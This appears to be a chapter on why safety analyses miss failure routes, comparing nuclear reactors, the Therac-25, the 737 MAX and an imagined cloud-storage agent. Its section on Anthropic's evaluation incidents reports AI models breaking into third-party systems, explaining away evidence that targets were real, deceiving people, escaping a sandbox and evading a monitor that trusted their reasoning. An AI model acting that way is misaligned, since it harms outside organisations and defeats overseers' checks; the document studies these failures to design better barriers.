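The storage company can test every barrier against every route on its list and still lose a volume through a route that isn't on it. Nuclear engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, which estimated how likely a reactor core was to melt. The study used fault trees and also event trees, which follow an accident forward from its start. Two years later the commission asked seven experts with differing views on nuclear safety to review the study.

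Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, endorsed the method but found that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. They could not tell whether its estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low. They concluded that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when drawing such trees.

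An analyst could prove a list of causes complete only by comparing it with a list of everything that can happen, which she doesn't have. She can prove that she has covered every case within a model, as Doshi and colleagues did for short sequences of tool calls, but not that the model contains everything that matters. Adding a branch labelled "any other cause" would make the tree complete by definition and give her somewhere to record a rough estimate of what she had missed, but she still could not tailor a barrier to a cause she can't describe.

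Lewis and his colleagues therefore asked the more practical question of whether the analysts could show, with reasonable assurance, that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. They called a missing accident sequence significant if it would at least double the total risk. The evidence in 1978 was mildly favourable. Nobody had found such a sequence since the study came out, and several hundred reactor-years of operation had revealed no unlisted precursor of a major accident, with the possible exception of a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant. The reviewers disagreed about how reassuring this was. Some thought missing sequences could raise the risk by a small multiple at most, while others had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up".

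Six months later, in March 1979, a reactor core at Three Mile Island partly melted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a government study that screened 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 for their risk of core damage. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second.

Analysts had considered both kinds of event. The accident at Three Mile Island combined a small loss of coolant with human error, and the Reactor Safety Study had identified both as important contributors to risk. Lewis and colleagues had complained that the commission's research and regulation did not reflect this. The study had also considered fires but judged their contribution negligible, and the reviewers were unconvinced. The storage company should therefore record the routes it dismisses and its reasons, because some of the "unlisted" routes that later cause trouble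 will be ones that somebody raised and others dismissed.

### Four kinds of omission

A route can be missing for several reasons, and each calls for a different kind of search. The storage examples are hypothetical.

| Omission | In the storage agent | What could reveal it before a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown fault | The provider's interface occasionally deletes the wrong volume when two requests arrive together | Testing and inspecting the part |
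| Unexamined interaction | The agent detaches an idle volume and waits a month for complaints, but a billing program deletes detached volumes after a week | Analysing the whole system after each change |
| False assumption about surroundings or people | The company believes that its test account cannot reach production | Checking the assumption directly |
| Agent's own way to its goal | The gate refuses a deletion, so the agent tells an engineer that the volume is empty and asks her to delete it | Letting the agent try in a closed environment |

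Routes that an agent finds for itself need separate analysis because an agent does not fail at random. Suppose there are ten ways to delete a volume, and the company has blocked the nine it knows about. A random fault, equally likely to take any of the ten, would get through one time in ten. An agent that keeps trying different ways would eventually find the open one, so the share of routes blocked is a poor guide to how safe that agent is.

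### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 machine treated cancer with electron or X-ray beams. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) examines how the manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had analysed the machine's safety.

In a fault tree drawn up in March 1983, AECL gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of one in 100 billion and selecting the wrong mode a probability of four in a billion. The company justified neither number. It counted only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or by random disturbances such as electromagnetic noise. It left out any remaining programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them.

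The tree included the right kind of event but omitted an important cause of it. A reviewer who checked only whether the tree mentioned a wrong energy would have missed the omission. AECL's confidence then slowed the investigation. In February 1986 the company told a clinic in Yakima, Washington, that an overdose was impossible. The next month a patient in Tyler, Texas, received one, and AECL again said that this could not happen. The Tyler clinic looked for an electrical fault, found none and put the machine back into service on 7 April. Nobody found the software problem until after the machine overdosed another patient four days later.

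An older model, the Therac-20, had related software errors but injured nobody. Independent circuits monitored its beam, and mechanical interlocks physically prevented unsafe settings. AECL left some of these protections out of the Therac-25 and relied more on software. The two machines differed in other ways too, but Leveson and Turner credit the interlocks with preventing injuries. The interlocks worked even though nobody knew about the errors they guarded against.

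AECL eventually reached a similar conclusion. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* describes its later study, which included software but gave every software event the same failure rate of one in 10,000 per hour, regardless of the type of event. More usefully, AECL hired a consultant to inspect the code. In the parts that controlled the beam's energy and its movement across the patient, the consultant found no sequence of steps that would go wrong, but the code was too complex to justify high confidence. AECL treated that uncertainty as sufficient reason to add interlocks that did not depend on the computer.

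Leveson and Turner write that most computer-related accidents come from errors in the requirements, such as omissions and conditions that the designers mishandled, rather than from unknown programming errors. Even a perfect inspection of the code might miss these errors, because the code does what its designers asked.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's safety assessment of the 737 MAX did consider the event that led to two crashes. The aircraft had a new software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. False readings from a single sensor activated it repeatedly on a flight from Jakarta in October 2018 and on another from Addis Ababa in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

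In its original assessment, Boeing considered what would happen if MCAS activated when it should not and moved the tail as far as it could, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). Boeing rated this hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the movement and counter it immediately. Federal guidance allowed manufacturers to assume this.

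Boeing tested the pilots' response in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, without simulating the fault that might have activated it. The pilots felt heavier controls and saw the nose drop. In the real flights, the false sensor reading also made the captain's control column shake and set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, so the crews had to work out which problem to deal with first.

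On the flight before the Jakarta crash, a different crew handled the same fault in the same aircraft by switching off the electric control of the tail, and continued to their destination. The next crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before losing control. The NTSB found that the crews of these two flights and of the Ethiopian Airlines flight that crashed later all responded differently from one another and from what Boeing had assumed.

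Testing a barrier without specifying a cause usually helps, because the result covers causes that nobody has thought of. In this case, it hid the problem, because the cause of the activation also made the pilots less able to respond. The storage company could make the same mistake by deleting one dummy volume on a quiet afternoon and timing the engineer's response. If a real fault deleted a volume and set off 50 other alerts, she might take much longer to respond.

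The aircraft also shows how interactions can go unexamined. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents the findings of a panel from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Because the MAX was a new version of an older aircraft, the rules required Boeing to reassess only what had changed and what the changes affected. The panel found that this worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects. During development, MCAS had changed from a fairly mild function for high-speed turns to a more aggressive one that also acted at low speeds. The panel warned that complex systems "may interact in unforeseeable ways", so a design can comply with every rule and still be unsafe. It wanted designers to remove hazards where possible instead of relying on pilots.

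The redesign followed that advice. The FAA (2020) reports that MCAS now compares two sensors, activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and stops while the pilots still have enough control to raise the nose. Comparing the sensors addresses the known cause, and the other two changes limit the damage whatever activates MCAS. The FAA also required that safety not depend on how quickly the crew completes an emergency procedure after any foreseeable failure of the tail control.

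While reviewing the whole system, Boeing and the FAA found an extremely rare failure in the flight control computers that would also have required the pilots to respond quickly. Boeing added a monitor to detect it and shut off the faulty commands. Neither crash had involved this failure, so an investigation limited to the causes of the crashes could easily have missed it.

### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

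Unlike the Therac-25 and MCAS, some of Anthropic's models looked for ways around their barriers. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The company added a fourth incident in September.

All four happened in tests where a model had to find a piece of information hidden in a fictional company's computers. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Neither Anthropic nor the partner that built all four tests knew about it. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look.

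| Model | What it reached | How it treated signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | A company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's database, after 15 outside systems had run its code | Explained the signs away as parts of a simulation |
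| Internal research model | One outside company's application | Concluded that it was using a copy of the internet, but stopped when it realised the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A machine that belonged to a third party | Hardly ever considered that the machine might be unrelated to the exercise |

The early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its intended target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times. An analyst who asks how an agent might fail to stop would probably think of an agent that doesn't try to, but might overlook one that tries, can't, and then looks for something else to do.

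These incidents give much less independent evidence than their number suggests, because one false assumption contributed to all of them. As a result, Anthropic has changed the wording of its prompts and now asks partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". If somebody leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the factual statement becomes false and may lead a model to treat real systems as part of a simulation.

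Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the configuration of the test environment. The company lacked clear limits in the prompt, routine checks that each environment was sealed, and monitoring that could intervene during a test. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, which left plenty of time to interrupt it. But Anthropic monitored only some high-risk tests as they happened, and generally reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards.

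In a security programme that began in April, Anthropic had already set its computing clusters to refuse all outgoing traffic unless somebody had allowed it. But its list of places that needed this block was incomplete and missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners.

The first search for incidents had a similar gap. It covered only the tests in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet, so it would miss any test that Anthropic wrongly believed was offline. The company found the missing transcripts in August while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic could not rely on the affected organisations to fill the gap, because the first two it managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

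Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, partly because the models had repeatedly said that they were in a simulation. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their words. It had since shown the results of Mythos 5's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79 percent came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in only about 1 percent of its actions.

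In further tests, the researchers replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 became more likely to say that the systems might be real, but its behaviour did not change significantly. An unambiguous statement that it had reached the public internet stopped it from continuing by the original route, but in 22 percent of those replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour partly to biased reasoning, in which the model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. An analyst who classified the incidents in July as "false statement in the prompt" would have recorded a real cause but missed these two.

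Newer models do better but still misbehave. Anthropic built a simulated version of the test in which the only solution lay outside the permitted limits. It counted the share of runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into a third party's system or deceiving a person:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% |
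| Claude Opus 5 | 31% |

These percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because another AI model was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also took these actions only when they had described the situation as somehow fake, which this time it was. The results show that the problem was not a one-off, but they do not show how often it would occur in ordinary use.

Anthropic now tests for such cases before release, but says it "did not anticipate them". It had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. It expects that other gaps remain. Anthropic has far more data on agents than the storage company, yet it learned from incidents that its own list was incomplete.

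### Listing effects instead of causes

The usual reply to the incompleteness argument is that designers do not need a complete list of causes. An agent can misread its situation in countless ways, but it can affect the outside world only through a tool, a credential or a connection. A company can list those and deny everything else by default. Anthropic believes that isolating the test environments as intended would have prevented the four incidents, and this would hold regardless of how the models reasoned.

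The argument has three steps:

1. Every effect on the outside world passes through some interface.
2. Each known interface refuses any operation that the company has not specifically allowed.
3. Therefore any unwanted effect must come either from an operation the company allowed or through an interface it did not know about.

The conclusion does not rule out unlisted routes, but it greatly narrows the search for them. The storage company has to find every credential that can delete a production volume, rather than imagine every reason the agent might try to delete one. The cloud provider can supply the list of credentials, and that list does not grow when somebody thinks of a new way for a model to go wrong.

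Jackson and colleagues describe a framework that applies a related idea to AI risks in general. The analyst starts with a system's capabilities, its knowledge, what its surroundings allow it to do, and the areas where it could cause harm, rather than with familiar scenarios. She traces routes forward from the system's features and backward from the harms. This still requires judgement, but she is less likely to miss a danger just because nobody has described it before.

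The storage agent's limited credential and sandbox already work this way, provided the company tests them by attempting forbidden operations. Anthropic now similarly requires its partners to check before every evaluation that the only outside connection is to the model's own interface. They should also have the model try to escape under close supervision, with no internet access and preferably inside a second sandbox.

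The fault tree shows how much this can help. Its listed causes produce ten unwanted requests a year, which the credential, the gate and the backups reduce to an average of 0.0085 losses. Suppose the company has overlooked causes that produce another 100 requests a year. If the same barriers work equally well against them, the total rises by 0.085 to 0.0935 losses a year. That is still just below the safety case's limit of 0.1, even though the analysts missed the causes of 100 of the 110 requests. All these figures are illustrative.

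### Where such limits fail

If the requests come through an interface that the company does not know about, only the backups would protect the data, and they fail 5 percent of the time. Fewer than two such deletions a year would use up the rest of the permitted risk, so the company can tolerate hardly any unknown interfaces, even though it can tolerate many unknown causes.

A simple test could have revealed Anthropic's open connection. A harder case prompted Anthropic's review. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a deliberately isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw in the software that enforced the isolation, and had then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A list of interfaces may also be incomplete. It is easier to check than a list of causes because testers can probe for openings, but an agent may be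 more skilled than the testers and find openings they missed.

Permitted operations can also do harm. Claude sent the false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police through an ordinary web form. If the storage company removed the *delete volume* tool, the agent could still use *send message* to tell an engineer that a live volume was empty, and she might then delete it with her own credential. The provider would record a normal deletion by an authorised person, and the agent's list of permitted operations would contain nothing that looked dangerous. People who act on what an agent writes are connections too, so the company should require engineers to check the provider's records before they delete anything.

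A limit also works only if the cause of the unintended action does not weaken it. On the 737 MAX, the sensor fault that activated MCAS also made the pilots less able to respond. One of Anthropic's monitors had a similar weakness. When Anthropic ran it on the Mythos 5 transcript afterwards, it flagged about 1 percent of the model's actions because it treated everything as simulated, based on the model's written reasoning. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Physical interlocks and narrow credentials avoid this problem because they do not depend on the agent's reasoning.

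Finally, denial by default is safe only when doing nothing is safe. If the storage agent's gate blocks every request, the company pays for some unused volumes. An aircraft's software can block a faulty function such as MCAS, but it cannot block every control command in flight while somebody investigates. An agent that restores failed services at night is more like the aircraft, because blocking all its actions would leave those services down. Its owner has to choose limits that prevent the worst actions but still let it do something useful.

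### Are some accidents normal?

The American sociologist Charles Perrow drew a more pessimistic conclusion from Three Mile Island. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems with both *interactive complexity* and *tight coupling*. Interactive complexity means that parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot foresee or quickly understand. Tight coupling means that one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in. In such a system, several small failures will sooner or later combine into a large one, however careful the staff are. By "normal" Perrow meant that these accidents are a property of the system, not that they are frequent. He also warned that safety devices can add to the complexity they are supposed to control.

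Critics point to organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres, which have run complex and dangerous operations for long periods with few serious accidents. Researchers who studied them credit constant training, backup staff and close attention to small errors. Critics also object that the theory is hard to test. After an accident, almost any system can seem complex and tightly coupled, and if no accident has happened, a supporter can say it has not happened yet.

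MCAS is good evidence for Perrow's warning about added devices, because Boeing introduced it to improve the aircraft's handling and it became the hazard. Leveson and Turner also say that most accidents come from complex interactions between components and activities, and that naming a single cause is usually a serious mistake. Anthropic's fourth incident fits this description, since it required a broken target, a faulty command for abandoning the task and an open connection, all in the same run.

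The three cases do not show that these accidents were inevitable. The Therac-20 had the interlocks that the Therac-25 needed. The 737 MAX had a second sensor that MCAS did not use as a check. Anthropic could have tested its partner's connection. A missing barrier is easy to name after an accident, so a fairer test is whether the designers had reason to include it without foreseeing the exact cause. In all three cases they did. A machine that can deliver a fatal dose should not rely on software alone, a function that can push an aircraft's nose down should not rely on one sensor, and a test that depends on isolation should include a check that the isolation works.

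Perrow's theory is more useful as design advice than as a prediction. If complexity and tight coupling make accidents worse, designers can reduce both. For the storage agent, that means fewer tools, a slower pace and deletions that engineers can reverse.

A design is simple when few of its parts can affect each other, even if it has more parts in total. The Therac-25 had fewer protective devices than the Therac-20, but it was harder to analyse because so much depended on one complicated program. A separate backup account adds a part, but if the agent can't access it, the account barely adds to the ways the agent can cause harm.

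A speed limit also reduces the damage from causes that nobody has listed. If the company allowed the agent three deletions an hour, it could still delete 72 volumes a day, more than enough for its average of 27 tasks. In the earlier example of a faulty list at 2 a.m., the agent without a limit could delete another 45 live volumes in the 15 minutes before the engineer halted it. With the limit, it could delete at most three in an hour. The full batch of 60 would take about 20 hours instead of 20 minutes, but that hardly matters for unused storage. As Anthropic's long test runs showed, though, the extra time is useful only if somebody is monitoring the agent.

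Reversible actions protect against the widest range of causes, but many actions cannot be made reversible. For example, no delay after the Therac-25 had irradiated its patients could have helped them. Perrow thought society should abandon some technologies whose accidents would be both unavoidable and catastrophic. The storage company faces a much smaller version of that choice. If it cannot find every credential that deletes production volumes, or cannot keep a copy out of the agent's reach, it can let the agent recommend deletions without giving it the *delete volume* tool. It would then have to pay somebody to check the recommendations, but that would cost little compared with losing its main database.
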